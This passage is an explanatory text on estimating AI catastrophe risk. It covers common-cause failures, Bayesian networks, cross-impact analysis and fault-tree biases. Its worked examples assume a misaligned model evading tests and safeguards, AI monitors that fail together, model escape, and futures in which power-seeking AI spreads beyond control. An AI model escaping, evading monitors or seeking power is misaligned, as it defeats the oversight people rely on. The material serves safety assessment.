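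The common cause also affects what the company should do. Halving the probability of any one source, both with and without intense competition, reduces the total to 0.023. Eliminating intense competition reduces it to 0.002, which is lower than the total after halving all three sources. But a small reduction in competition helps much less. An agreement between companies would have to lower the chance of intense competition from 50% to about 24% to help as much as halving one source.

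### Alternative routes to the same harm

Dependence has the opposite effect when any one of several routes is enough. Suppose a catastrophe could happen because criminals steal a model (probability 0.2) or because the model escapes (probability 0.3). If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.44. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 0.3, if every theft coincides with an escape, to 0.5, if the two never coincide.

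Suppose intense competition again has a probability of 0.5 and makes both routes more likely. The chances of theft and escape are 0.35 and 0.5 with intense competition, and 0.05 and 0.1 without it. The overall probabilities are still 0.2 and 0.3, but the chance of both rises from 0.06 to 0.09. The chance of at least one therefore falls from 0.44 to 0.41, because cases where both happen count only once. The assessor should also report the chance of both if two disasters would be worse than one.

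Most assessments combine probabilities in both ways. Suppose two companies each have the three sources in the table above and face the same competition. The chance that at least one company loses control is 8.8%, but assuming independence throughout gives 4.7%. Correctly calculating 4.6% for each company and then treating the companies as independent gives 9.0%, which is only slightly too high. When the probabilities are this small, ignoring dependence within a route causes a much larger error than ignoring it between routes.

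Small risks can also add up to a large one. Ten independent sources, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, give a total risk of 9.6%. To keep the total to 1%, a company would have to hold each source to about 0.1%. A limit on each source therefore limits the total only if someone also knows how many sources there are.

Adding the ten probabilities would give 10%, which is close enough for most purposes, but adding larger probabilities can give a total that is much too high. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, the probabilities of ten independent failures, at 0.1 each, add up to 1, but the chance of at least one failure is 0.65.

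### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail for the same reason. For instance, a backup part may be useless if it came from the same factory as the original and has the same defect.

One of Ruijters and Stoelinga's examples is a computer with two processing units that share a power supply. In a simplified version, each unit fails if its own processor or the power supply fails, and each part has a 10% chance of failing. Each unit then has a 19% chance of failing. Squaring this gives a 3.6% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 10.9%, because the power supply can stop both units by itself.

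For *Issue 145*, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated how much common causes matter in nuclear plants. They set the common-cause terms to zero in existing risk models of five plants and recalculated the results. The estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core fell by 12% to 59%, with an average of 34%. The models did not include every common cause, so the true share may be larger.

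Common causes matter most in systems with many backups. Suppose three AI monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same action one time in a million. But if 5% of each monitor's misses come from a weakness that all three share, perhaps because the company built them on the same language model, all three will miss about one dangerous action in 2,000. Adding a fourth monitor with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

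To find common causes, engineers list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would bring down the system. Experts then look for any single cause that could produce several failures in the same set. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that software cannot find these causes from the fault tree alone, because the tree does not include them. When the experts find one, they add it to the tree as an event that can trigger each of the failures.

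Analysts following NRC guidance look for groups of parts with the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. NRC staff also suggested checking whether failures cluster in time, since independent failures should be spread out at random. An AI company could check the dates of its monitors' misses in the same way. If most of the misses came in the weeks before product launches, overworked staff might be a common cause.

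Tests can miss a common cause of failure if they are easier than real conditions. For example, some reactor valves open during a test but might not open against the high pressure of an accident. Several similar valves could pass every test, however often it is repeated, and still fail together in an accident.

Engineers can also overestimate how likely parts are to fail from a common cause. The NRC warns that this can happen when they are unsure how to group the parts, and that it could distort decisions based on the results. Two AI safeguards do not necessarily fail together just because they belong to the same company.

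### Bayesian networks

An assessor can build a common cause into the calculation with a Bayesian network. In the three-source example, the network has four events, intense competition and the three sources, with an arrow from competition to each source. The probability table for competition contains one number, 0.5. Each source's table contains two, the probability of the source if competition is intense and the probability if it is not.

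The assessor therefore needs seven numbers instead of the 15 it would take to describe every combination of four yes-or-no events. The network requires fewer because it leaves out some arrows. Leaving out an arrow between tests and safeguards means that, once the assessor knows how intense competition is, learning that the tests failed doesn't change the estimate for the safeguards. If that is wrong, for example because one overworked team is responsible for both, the network needs another arrow or another common cause.

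The assessor can also work backwards from new evidence. Suppose an audit shows that the company's tests would miss a misaligned model, but nobody knows how intense competition is. The chance that competition is intense rises from 50% to 75%. The chance that the safeguards would fail therefore rises from 30% to 40%, even though nobody has inspected them. The chance of losing control rises from 4.6% to 11.5%.

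In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to set limits on risk. They reviewed the cyber thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and found that most treat risk as yes-or-no and use vague terms such as "meaningful" help to attackers. A few are more exact, such as one from the AI company Magic, which sets the limit at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

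Under the proposal, researchers would break a threshold into measurable variables, such as how convincing a model's phishing emails are, how independently it can work and how well victims defend themselves. They would connect the variables with arrows to form a network and estimate the probabilities from tests, incident data and expert judgement. The final variable would be the level of risk, with possible values such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". A regulator could then require action when the probability of "intolerable" passed an agreed limit.

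Researchers can treat an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations and combine these with real ones. Suppose an expert thinks a filter misses 10% of phishing emails, and the researchers count this opinion as 20 emails, two of them missed. If the filter then misses nine of 30 real phishing emails in a test, the combined estimate is 11 out of 50, or 22%. The more real data the researchers collect, the less the expert's opinion affects the combined estimate.

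Once the network exists, an assessor can change one probability at a time to see which has the most effect, or test a hypothetical scenario, such as a sudden improvement in AI's ability to find software flaws. Jackson and colleagues also cite uses of Bayesian networks in fields with few past accidents, including ship collisions and chains of explosions at industrial plants.

Proponents of this approach acknowledge several difficulties. Some of the available data come from security companies, which may exaggerate a threat to sell their products. Researchers would have to keep revising the network's arrows as well as its numbers. There is no record of intolerable AI catastrophes to check a network against, so proponents suggest partial checks, such as testing whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted a later attack. One candidate for this test is a 2025 espionage campaign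 in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

The proposal does not set a threshold, and Jackson and colleagues say that what counts as intolerable is a question for society, not statistics. They also argue that Bayesian networks can give meaningful results when data are scarce. They are right in the sense that a network makes experts' judgements consistent with one another and shows what follows from them. But if experts supplied every number, the total is still an expert opinion, and it will be wrong if the experts all make the same mistake.

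### How many dependencies to include

In their 2026 paper on a workshop with 22 experts, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent. They say this assumption is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

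Uncertainty about a model's abilities has the same effect on the total as a common cause. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attackers' AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each step succeeds 90% of the time with a strong AI and 50% of the time with a weak one. Each step therefore succeeds 70% of the time on average, and multiplying the five averages gives a 17% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The correct figure is 31%, because a strong AI helps with all five steps.

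SaferAI's cyber models make each step conditional on the one before. They do not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people.

One reason to assume independence is that it saves work. A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Even knowing how every pair is related may not be enough to calculate the chance of all the events happening together. If somebody tosses two fair coins, the events "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the coins match" are independent in pairs, but any two of them guarantee the third. The chance of all three is therefore 1 in 4, while multiplying their separate probabilities gives 1 in 8.

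Jackson and colleagues see a strong practical argument for keeping models small, because every dependence the assessor adds needs an estimate, which may be too uncertain to improve the result. Many people at the workshop also doubted that the available data could support more complicated models. Extra detail might only make the results look more accurate than they are.

This is a good reason to use fewer sources, but a weaker reason to treat the remaining ones as independent. Leaving out a dependence amounts to estimating it as zero. Adding a common cause also takes far fewer estimates than covering every pair. Ten independent sources need ten probabilities. One common cause that affects all of them adds 11 more, while estimating the pairs adds 45.

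A team can also make its risk model smaller by merging closely related sources. In the three-source example, it could replace tests and safeguards with a single question: "If the company builds a misaligned model, what is the chance that it fails both to detect the problem and to contain the model?" The correct answer is 23%, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives the right total. But an expert who estimated the two failures separately and multiplied the results would say 12%. Merging the sources doesn't remove the dependence between them, and the expert now has to account for it unaided.

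Merging works best when people have seen the combined outcome many times. Murray and colleagues point out that experts can often estimate directly whether state hackers will get into a network, using knowledge that a detailed list of methods would leave out. Nobody has comparable experience of a company losing control of a dangerous model, so keeping the common cause explicit is safer for that question.

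An assessor can reasonably start with a few sources, add the one or two common causes that affect most of them, and see how much the total changes. If the total stays on the same side of the company's limit under any plausible dependence between the sources, the assessor can stop there. Otherwise, the dependence deserves as much attention as the sources themselves.

### Ranking sources by their effect on the total

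The most likely source is not necessarily the best one for a company to work on first. In the three-source example, failed tests are twice as likely as a misaligned model, but halving either probability has the same effect because the catastrophe requires both. When the sources are alternative routes to the catastrophe, halving the more likely one reduces the total more. If theft and escape are independent, for example, halving the 0.3 chance of escape reduces the total from 0.44 to 0.32, while halving the 0.2 chance of theft reduces it to 0.37.

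Ruijters and Stoelinga describe measures of a part's importance to a system. One, Vesely-Fussell importance, is the share of system failures in which the part has failed. Another, risk reduction worth, is how much more reliable the system would become if engineers improved the part as far as possible.

The three sources in the example tie on both measures, because each is present in every catastrophe and eliminating any one would reduce the total to zero. Intense competition is present in 98% of catastrophes, so it scores slightly lower on both. A company can rarely eliminate a source, so it is more useful to compare the improvements it could make and what they would cost.

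The timing of an improvement can matter as much as its size. Suppose new tests reduce the company's overall chance of missing a problem from 0.4 to 0.3. The total risk barely changes, from 0.046 to 0.045, if the new tests help only when competition is not intense, but it falls to 0.031 if they help only when competition is intense. A safety team that knows only the overall figure of 0.3 would think the two options equally good.

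Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. They also argue that two models can be useful together even if their damage estimates differ widely, as long as they rank the possible safeguards in the same order. But if both models leave out the same common cause, they may produce the same wrong order.

### Additive risk budgets

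Some methods divide the total risk into shares that add up to it. Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose CENTRY, a system that monitors an AI in use and continually estimates how much of the risk comes from its datasets, its hardware, and its models or algorithms. Each source has a maximum allowed risk, and these limits together make up a budget for the whole AI system. When the estimated risk is too high, CENTRY changes how the AI uses its data, computing resources or models.

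Risk here means expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Expected harms are easier to add than probabilities. If one kind of accident has an expected loss of $2 million a year and another has $3 million, and their damage does not overlap, the total expected loss is $5 million a year whether or not the accidents are related.

When a harm needs several components at once, an additive scheme can divide the loss among them in more than one way. Suppose a flawed dataset and a powerful model together produce an expected loss of $10 million, but neither would cause any loss without the other. The scheme could assign the whole $10 million to the dataset, all of it to the model, or half to each. All three choices give the correct total, but they rank the components differently. If each component had a limit of $6 million, either of the first two choices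 would put one component over its limit, while the equal split would keep both under.

Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the rating procedure absorbs interactions into the three components. They do not claim that the components are independent or that one can tell from an AI's behaviour alone how much each contributes. They call the division a first approximation, to which others could add human oversight, outside tools or separate terms for interactions.

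A budget of this kind could still help a company notice that the total is rising and decide who should investigate. But a component's share does not show how much fixing it would reduce the risk. If an additive scheme split the 0.046 chance of losing control equally between the three sources, each would have a share of about 0.015. Halving one source would then appear to reduce the risk by less than 0.008, when it would actually reduce it by 0.023, three times as much. Competition would have no share, even though removing it would prevent almost all of the risk.

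## Cross-impact analysis

The calculation for the three sources of loss of control relied on knowing how competition affects each of them. Often nobody knows what the common causes are or how strong they are. Analysts can then use cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely each event is by itself and how likely it would be if one of the others occurred. The analysts put the answers in a table, called a cross-impact matrix, and use it to work out which combinations of events are likely.

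Koessler and Schuett suggest that an AI company could use the method to plan for competition over the next few years. Its list of events might include rivals releasing new models, existing companies raising money and new companies starting up. The company could then examine how its own decision to release a model would change the chances of the other events.

### From card game to computer program

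Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to find out whether people could make forecasts from their views about how future events might affect one another. Gordon's *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) describes their first version, a game called *Future* that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described a future event and gave its probability. A player rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened and, if it did, turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. For example, a card might raise the probability of event 12 by 10% and lower that of event 53 by 15%. Players could also invest in events they wanted, though the best investment might be in a different event that made the desired one more likely.

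In 1968, Gordon and his colleague Hayward wrote a program that played almost the same game many times and counted how often each event happened. Other researchers soon produced their own versions, which differ mainly in what the numbers in the matrix mean and how analysts use them.

### Filling in the matrix

The analyst usually draws up the list of events from published research and interviews with experts. Most studies use between 10 and 40 events. Each extra event adds a lot of work, because n events require n² − n conditional estimates, which is 90 for 10 events and 1,560 for 40. But if the analyst leaves an event out, the study omits its influence on the other events.

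The experts then estimate the probability that each event will occur by a given date. Gordon describes two ways to do this. Experts can assume that none of the other events has happened, in which case the later calculation adds the other events' influence. Or they can allow for the other events from the start, which gives ordinary probabilities like those in the three-source example. The instructions have to make clear which method to use, because an expert might give a failed shutdown a 2% chance if nothing else has gone wrong, but a 10% chance after allowing for everything that might.

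Finally, the experts answer a question about each pair: "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" In the three-source example, a misaligned model and missed tests occur together with probability 0.10, a misaligned model and failed safeguards with probability 0.08, and missed tests and failed safeguards with probability 0.16. Experts who judged all of this correctly would produce the following matrix:

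| If this event occurs | Chance of a misaligned model | Chance that tests miss the problem | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the others | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The company builds a misaligned model | – | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Tests miss the problem | 0.25 | – | 0.40 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.27 | 0.53 | – |

The 0.50, for example, is 0.10 divided by 0.20. Competition does not appear in the matrix, but it makes every conditional probability higher than the figure at the top of its column.

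Entries in opposite directions, such as the 0.50 and the 0.25, give the same probability that both events happen, since 0.20 × 0.50 and 0.40 × 0.25 both equal 0.10. Such a pair isn't evidence of a feedback loop in which each event encourages the other.

### Checking that the answers fit together

Real experts' answers are rarely this consistent. Suppose they again give a probability of 0.2 that the model is misaligned and 0.4 that tests miss the problem. They also give a probability of 0.5 that tests miss the problem if the model is misaligned, and 0.4 that the model is misaligned if tests miss the problem. Their answer about the tests implies that both events occur with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, but their answer about the model implies 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. These results should be equal, so at least one of the four numbers must be wrong.

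Gordon gives limits that every conditional probability has to respect:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

If event A has a 50% chance and event B a 60% chance, both must happen in at least 10 and at most 50 out of 100 imagined futures. The chance of A given B is therefore between 10 in 60, or about 0.17, and 50 in 60, or about 0.83.

Each limit applies to only one answer, so two answers can both pass and still contradict each other. In the example above, the chance of a misaligned model given missed tests can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the answer of 0.4 passes. The chance of missed tests given a misaligned model can be any probability, so the answer of 0.5 passes too.

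Gordon's four-event example contains the same contradiction if its figures are ordinary conditional probabilities. Event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and event 2 a probability of 0.40. If event 2 occurs, the probability of event 1 rises to 0.60, so the probability of both is 0.24. If event 1 occurs, the probability of event 2 rises to 0.50, so the probability of both is 0.125.

Only the experts can decide which answer to change, and Gordon considers what they learn from doing so one of the main benefits of the method. With dozens of events, though, it can be very hard to find the answer at fault. *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends checking consistency throughout the questioning. Before each new question, a computer works out the lowest and highest answers that would fit the earlier ones. In the example above,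 after answers of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, it would accept only 0.25 for the remaining question.

This also catches contradictions among three or more events. If three events each have a probability of 0.5, any two of them could be mutually exclusive, but all three could not, because their probabilities add up to 1.5 and the total for mutually exclusive events cannot exceed 1.

### What the pairs leave open

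Even a consistent matrix may not determine the probability that the assessor wants. In the three-source example, the chance of all three events could be anywhere from 0 to 0.08 with the same separate and conditional probabilities. It cannot be higher because a misaligned model and failed safeguards occur together only 8% of the time, with or without missed tests. It would be 0 if the safeguards always held whenever the company built a misaligned model and its tests missed the problem.

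Knowing about the pairs narrows the range, since the separate probabilities alone allowed anything up to 0.2. But the remaining range includes both the correct answer, 0.046, and the 0.024 that comes from assuming independence. An assessor could know that every pair is dependent and still be unable to rule out the total for independent events.

One more question would determine the total: "If the company builds a misaligned model and its tests miss the problem, what is the chance that the safeguards fail?" The correct answer, 0.46, gives 0.046. But ten events form 120 groups of three, plus all the larger groups, so experts can't answer a question about every combination.

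### Simulating the future

Gordon's program fills the gap by simulation. It works with odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, and calculates how much each event multiplies the odds of every other. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is lower than the event's probability, the event occurs.
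2. It adjusts the odds of the other events, using one set of multipliers if the event occurred and another if it did not.
3. It continues until it has decided every event, which completes one imagined future.
4. It repeats the whole process many times and counts how often each event occurs.

In the three-source example, the safeguards start with a 0.3 probability of failing, which is odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. A misaligned model raises the probability to 0.4 and the odds to 0.67, multiplying the odds by about 1.56. Missed tests have the same effect. If both occur, a program that multiplies by 1.56 twice gets odds of 1.04, or a probability of 0.51, but the correct probability is 0.46. Averaged over every order in which the program might pick the events, all three occur in about 5.1% of runs instead of 4.6%.

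That is fairly close, but partly by luck. No expert said the effects multiply this way. The same matrix could describe a company whose real risk was 1% or 7%, and the simulation would still give 5.1%.

Running the program for longer does not correct this, but it does improve estimates for unlikely scenarios. Roponen and Salo (2023) explain in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* that a simulation needs a very large number of runs to estimate the probability of such scenarios accurately. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in any of 10,000 runs. Koessler and Schuett similarly warn that simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes.

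Some shortcuts make the neglect much worse. In 1972, Murray Turoff generated scenarios by assuming that events with a probability below 0.5 did not occur and that all others did. In the three-source example, this method would produce a scenario in which nothing goes wrong.

### Correlation and causal influence

Once the program works, the analyst can vary the inputs to see which have the most effect. Gordon suggests raising an event's initial probability to represent investment in research, or changing the link between two events to represent a new policy.

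Analysts can easily confuse correlation with cause here. Koessler and Schuett distinguish cross-impact analysis, which establishes correlations between events, from causal mapping, which looks for influences. In the matrix, the chance of a misaligned model is 25% if the tests miss the problem, and the same figures imply about 17% if they do not. This difference arises because intense competition leads both to worse training and to tests that miss the problem. Better tests would not change the training in this example, so an analyst who treated the difference as an effect would wrongly conclude that perfect tests reduce the chance of building a misaligned model from 20% to 17%.

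Salo and colleagues define a cross-impact as how many times more likely one event becomes once we know that the other has occurred, a wording chosen to avoid suggesting a cause. For a misaligned model and missed tests, this is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. The result is the same in the other direction, 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25, so the experts face half as many questions and can't contradict themselves about a pair in the way described above. Roponen and Salo add that the known event may happen after the other one. They also cite evidence that people are better at judging relative sizes than at giving absolute numbers.

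A company can't use the ratio to decide what to fix. For that, it needs to ask experts about an intervention, such as "If we improved the tests and changed nothing else, how often would the safeguards fail?" Experts can interpret Gordon's wording, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?", as a question about either a conditional probability or an intervention. Experts who think about causes may reasonably give different answers for the effect of m on n and the effect of n on m, because an earthquake can damage a reactor but a damaged reactor does not cause earthquakes. The analyst should put such answers on a causal map and not treat them as conditional probabilities.

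### Cross-impact balances

Some versions of the method don't use probabilities. The best known in recent work on climate policy is cross-impact balances, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006. Experts list several possible outcomes for each factor, then rate from −3 to 3 how strongly each outcome discourages or promotes the outcomes of every other factor.

A program then examines each combination of outcomes. For each factor, it adds up the scores that the rest of the combination gives to each possible outcome. The combination counts as consistent only if every factor's chosen outcome scores at least as high as its alternatives.

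For example, suppose that intense competition scores 2 for tests that miss a problem and −2 for tests that catch it. Milder competition has the opposite scores, and the tests have no influence on competition. The method accepts intense competition with tests that miss the problem and milder competition with tests that catch it, and rejects the other two combinations. But in the three-source example, there is a 20% chance of intense competition with tests that catch the problem, and a 10% chance of milder competition with tests that miss it. The method would therefore discard futures with a combined probability of 30%.

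Salo and colleagues consider this too restrictive for risk assessment. In one of Weimer-Jehle's examples, with five factors, only 3 of the 324 possible scenarios are consistent. Salo and colleagues also constructed small matrices in which no scenario is consistent. The total risk is a sum over all scenarios, so leaving some out makes it too low unless the analyst raises the estimates for the others. They argue that for dangerous systems it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it, because ignoring a real danger can do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

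There is still a reasonable case for the balance method. Salo and colleagues accept that it does not automatically make a system look too safe, provided that analysts deliberately pick dangerous scenarios and adjust for the ones they leave out. In the example above, the rejected scenarios account for only 0.1 of the 4.6 percentage points of risk, so discarding them would do little harm. But the analyst knows this only because the example has probabilities. Salo and colleagues object that a balance analysis provides no coherent way to check whether the adjustment is large enough.

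Roponen and Salo note that methods without probabilities are easy to use and well suited to exploration. Koessler and Schuett, citing a 2020 article by Schweizer on cross-impact balances, suggest that insisting on internal consistency might make forecasts more accurate. A defender could also reply that the method is for finding self-sustaining situations, such as a race in which each company's shortcuts encourage the others, not for adding up risk. This is a good reason to use it for finding scenarios, as long as the assessor estimates total risk another way.

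### Calculating upper and lower bounds

Salo and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps every scenario. Three yes-or-no events can combine into eight scenarios, whose probabilities must add up to 1. Each expert statement constrains those eight probabilities. If an expert says that the tests have between a 35% and a 45% chance of missing a problem, the four scenarios in which they miss it must have a combined probability in that range. A computer then searches for the highest and lowest total risk that satisfy all the constraints. The range from 0 to 0.08 in the three-source example came from this kind of search.

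If the highest possible risk is below the tolerable limit, the assessor can call the system safe. If the lowest possible risk is above the limit, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the assessor needs more information. With a limit of 10%, the company in the example could call its system safe, because the highest possible risk is 8%. With a limit of 6%, it would have to go back to the experts. They might say that safeguards have a 40% to 55% chance of failing once the company has built a misaligned model and its tests have missed the problem. The total risk would then be between 4% and 5.5%, which is below the limit.

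Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, had already derived bounds on the probability that several events occur together, and suggested that these could replace simulation.

Salo and colleagues illustrate their method with a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. They consider nine factors, including earthquakes, the flow of water and the size of cracks, which make 1,152 scenarios. For each scenario they had an estimate of the chance that people would receive a radiation dose above a safety threshold. They took the probabilities and dependencies from an earlier Bayesian network of the site. A major earthquake, for instance, makes rapid decay of the barriers between 1.6 and 7 times more likely. They then calculated the upper bound three times, adding information each time:

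| Information | Highest possible chance of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|
| Separate probabilities only | 0.576 |
| Also the dependencies between linked factors | 0.571 |
| Also near-independence among the six factors that no other factor influences | 0.427 |

Salo and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrative and do not show whether the real site is safe. They give no lower bounds, so the width of the range is unclear.

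Information about dependencies hardly changed the result. Most of the reduction came from assuming that these six factors were almost independent, which placed many tight constraints on the scenarios. That assumption may be reasonable for water and earthquakes. But many sources of AI risk share causes such as competition, so an assessor who obtained a low bound this way would have to defend the assumption separately.

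The method also requires an estimate of the harm in every scenario, and eleven factors with three outcomes each produce 177,147 scenarios. Salo and colleagues could use computer models for this, but nobody has an equivalent model of a company losing control of an AI system. They suggest that experts could instead estimate the harm for combinations of the two or three factors that matter most.

Roponen and Salo use a related approach that produces a single probability for each scenario, even when some of the experts' answers conflict. Unlike a simulation, it always gives the same probabilities for the same answers, and an analyst can use the results to build a Bayesian network. Roponen and Salo applied it to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces. Single figures are easier to use in a decision than a range, but they do not show how many other figures would fit the same answers.

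### Kilian and colleagues on the future of AI

Koessler and Schuett's example of cross-impact analysis applied to AI is *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022). Kilian and colleagues call their method general morphological analysis, which divides a problem into dimensions, lists the possible states of each and explores the combinations. They used 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress and the strength of international governance, with 47 possible states, or "conditions", in total. This gave more than 15 million combinations.

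Responses were sought from AI researchers, risk analysts, people in AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence, and online forums about AI alignment. Respondents returned 79 surveys on how likely the conditions were and 42 on how much impact they would have. Ratings from respondents with only basic knowledge of the subject varied much more than those from specialists.

The respondents rated each condition separately and did not estimate how likely one would be if another occurred, which is the central question in Gordon's method. Kilian and colleagues instead calculated correlations from these ratings. Some were extremely strong, such as 0.99 between race dynamics and the type of developer. This means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but it does not show that a race makes a particular type of developer more likely to succeed, or the reverse.

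The study also combined conditions by averaging their ratings. Respondents gave human-level AI a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition to advanced AI a likelihood of 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. The probability that both happen is at most 0.51, and would be 0.28 if the two were independent. The pair scores can help sort scenarios, but they should not be used as probabilities in a fault tree.

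After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, Kilian and colleagues had 1,120 left. They used a clustering program, which groups similar values, to sort them into four possible futures. Analysts choose the number of clusters, so the data alone did not determine it.

| Future | Main features | Arrival of advanced AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow progress; countries turn inward; AI spreads widely | After more than 40 years | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
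| Accelerating Change | Moderate progress; rival blocs; technology companies gain power over states | In 20 to 40 years | Change too fast for institutions to manage |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many AI systems interact and adapt across networks | In 20 to 40 years | Systems with the wrong goals spread beyond control |
| Emergence | A sudden leap in ability outside the West, during an arms race | Within 20 years | AI systems that seek power |

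Kilian and colleagues judged Emergence the least likely and most harmful of the four futures. Including it means the analysis covers an extreme outcome that a simulation of the most likely futures might leave out. The dates reflect opinion in 2022 and are now outdated. A company could still use the four futures to test whether its safety plans depend on one course of events, but it would need other evidence to estimate how likely each future is.

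### Evidence that the method works

Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis is accurate, but no empirical studies. But at least one study, *Validating Cross-Impact Analysis in Project Risk Management* (Bañuls, López-Vargas and colleagues, 2016), had compared the method's forecasts with the results of 22 projects at an industrial engineering company.

Senior managers chose 13 events, such as the client cooperating, the plan proving adequate and the project finishing on time. They estimated the probabilities from company records and more than 20 years of experience. The researchers gave the model the starting conditions of each project, including whether the team had the right skills, and compared its forecasts with what happened. The forecasts were wrong 6.35% of the time. When the researchers also entered what had happened during the project, the model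 got about 3.57% of the final results wrong.

These are good scores. Going by the managers' initial probabilities, someone who always guessed the more common outcome would have been wrong about a third of the time. But Turoff co-wrote the study and devised the version of the method it used, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The study also provides little evidence about catastrophes. The managers had records of many similar projects, and most of the events they considered happened in more than half of those projects. An event with a 1% chance would probably not occur in 22 projects, so a model could badly misjudge it and still get a perfect score. Bañuls and colleagues say that accuracy depends strongly on the judgement of the people who supply the estimates, and that future studies should look for ways to check the results where no historical data exist.

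Jackson and Lawton concluded in 1976 that the method, as it then stood, had too many probability problems for quantitative use. They still recommended it for promoting discussion, and thought some of the results could roughly guide forecasts. Newer versions remove many of the contradictions that worried them, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. Salo and colleagues suggest testing such estimates by comparing the ratios stated in old cross-impact studies with how often the events occurred together. An AI company could start collecting such evidence by asking its experts about frequent events, such as missed alerts and late safety reviews, as well as rare ones.

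Time is another obstacle. Koessler and Schuett estimate that gathering and analysing the opinions can take up to several months, depending on the number of experts and events. They "encourage" AI companies to use the method before especially important decisions, such as releasing a new model, which is a weaker recommendation than the one they give the Delphi technique. They advise starting with the company's own experts and existing software, some of it free, and bringing in outsiders only if the first attempt proves useful. They also advise asking for probabilities instead of scores on a scale, since the company can't tell from a score of 2 whether a risk has doubled or gone up tenfold.

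## How the way a risk is divided changes the estimate

An assessor's estimate of a risk tends to rise when they list more ways for the harm to happen, and to fall when they list more steps that must come first, even though the way a risk is divided doesn't change its actual probability. Two careful teams with the same evidence can therefore reach different totals because one listed many possible causes and the other listed many required steps.

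### Missing branches in a fault tree

In *Fault trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree leaves something out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment in detail. College students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. One group saw six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the six, so "all other problems" also had to cover the missing three.

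| Failures per 100 due to | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29 people) | Second shortened tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" with full allowance for missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

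The first shortened tree left out causes that people with the full tree blamed for 39 failures in 100. "All other problems" should therefore have gone up by 39, but it went up by only about 6. People assigned the rest to the branches they could see, raising the battery's share from 26 to 43, even though the instructions said that the listed categories probably did not cover everything.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Mechanics with the first shortened tree gave "all other problems" 21.5, while the answers of those with the full tree implied 44.1. The mechanics allowed for more of the missing causes than the students did, but this difference may be due to chance because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. In another study, people with a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to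 fail at all.

If an assessor asks experts to divide the risk of an AI catastrophe between theft of a model, misuse by customers and "anything else", their estimate for "anything else" will probably be too low, and the total may be too low as well.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability.** People judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a missing branch gives them no reminder.
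- **Ambiguity.** People are unsure where a cause belongs and count it under a branch they can see. A corroded battery cable, for example, could be a fault in the battery or in the starting system.
- **Credibility.** People trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

Researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately watched people think of causes and sort them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it when the causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the effect, so telling experts not to trust the tree will probably do little good. Having them write down their own causes before they see the tree, and defining its branches clearly, should help more.

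### Listing more ways for something to happen

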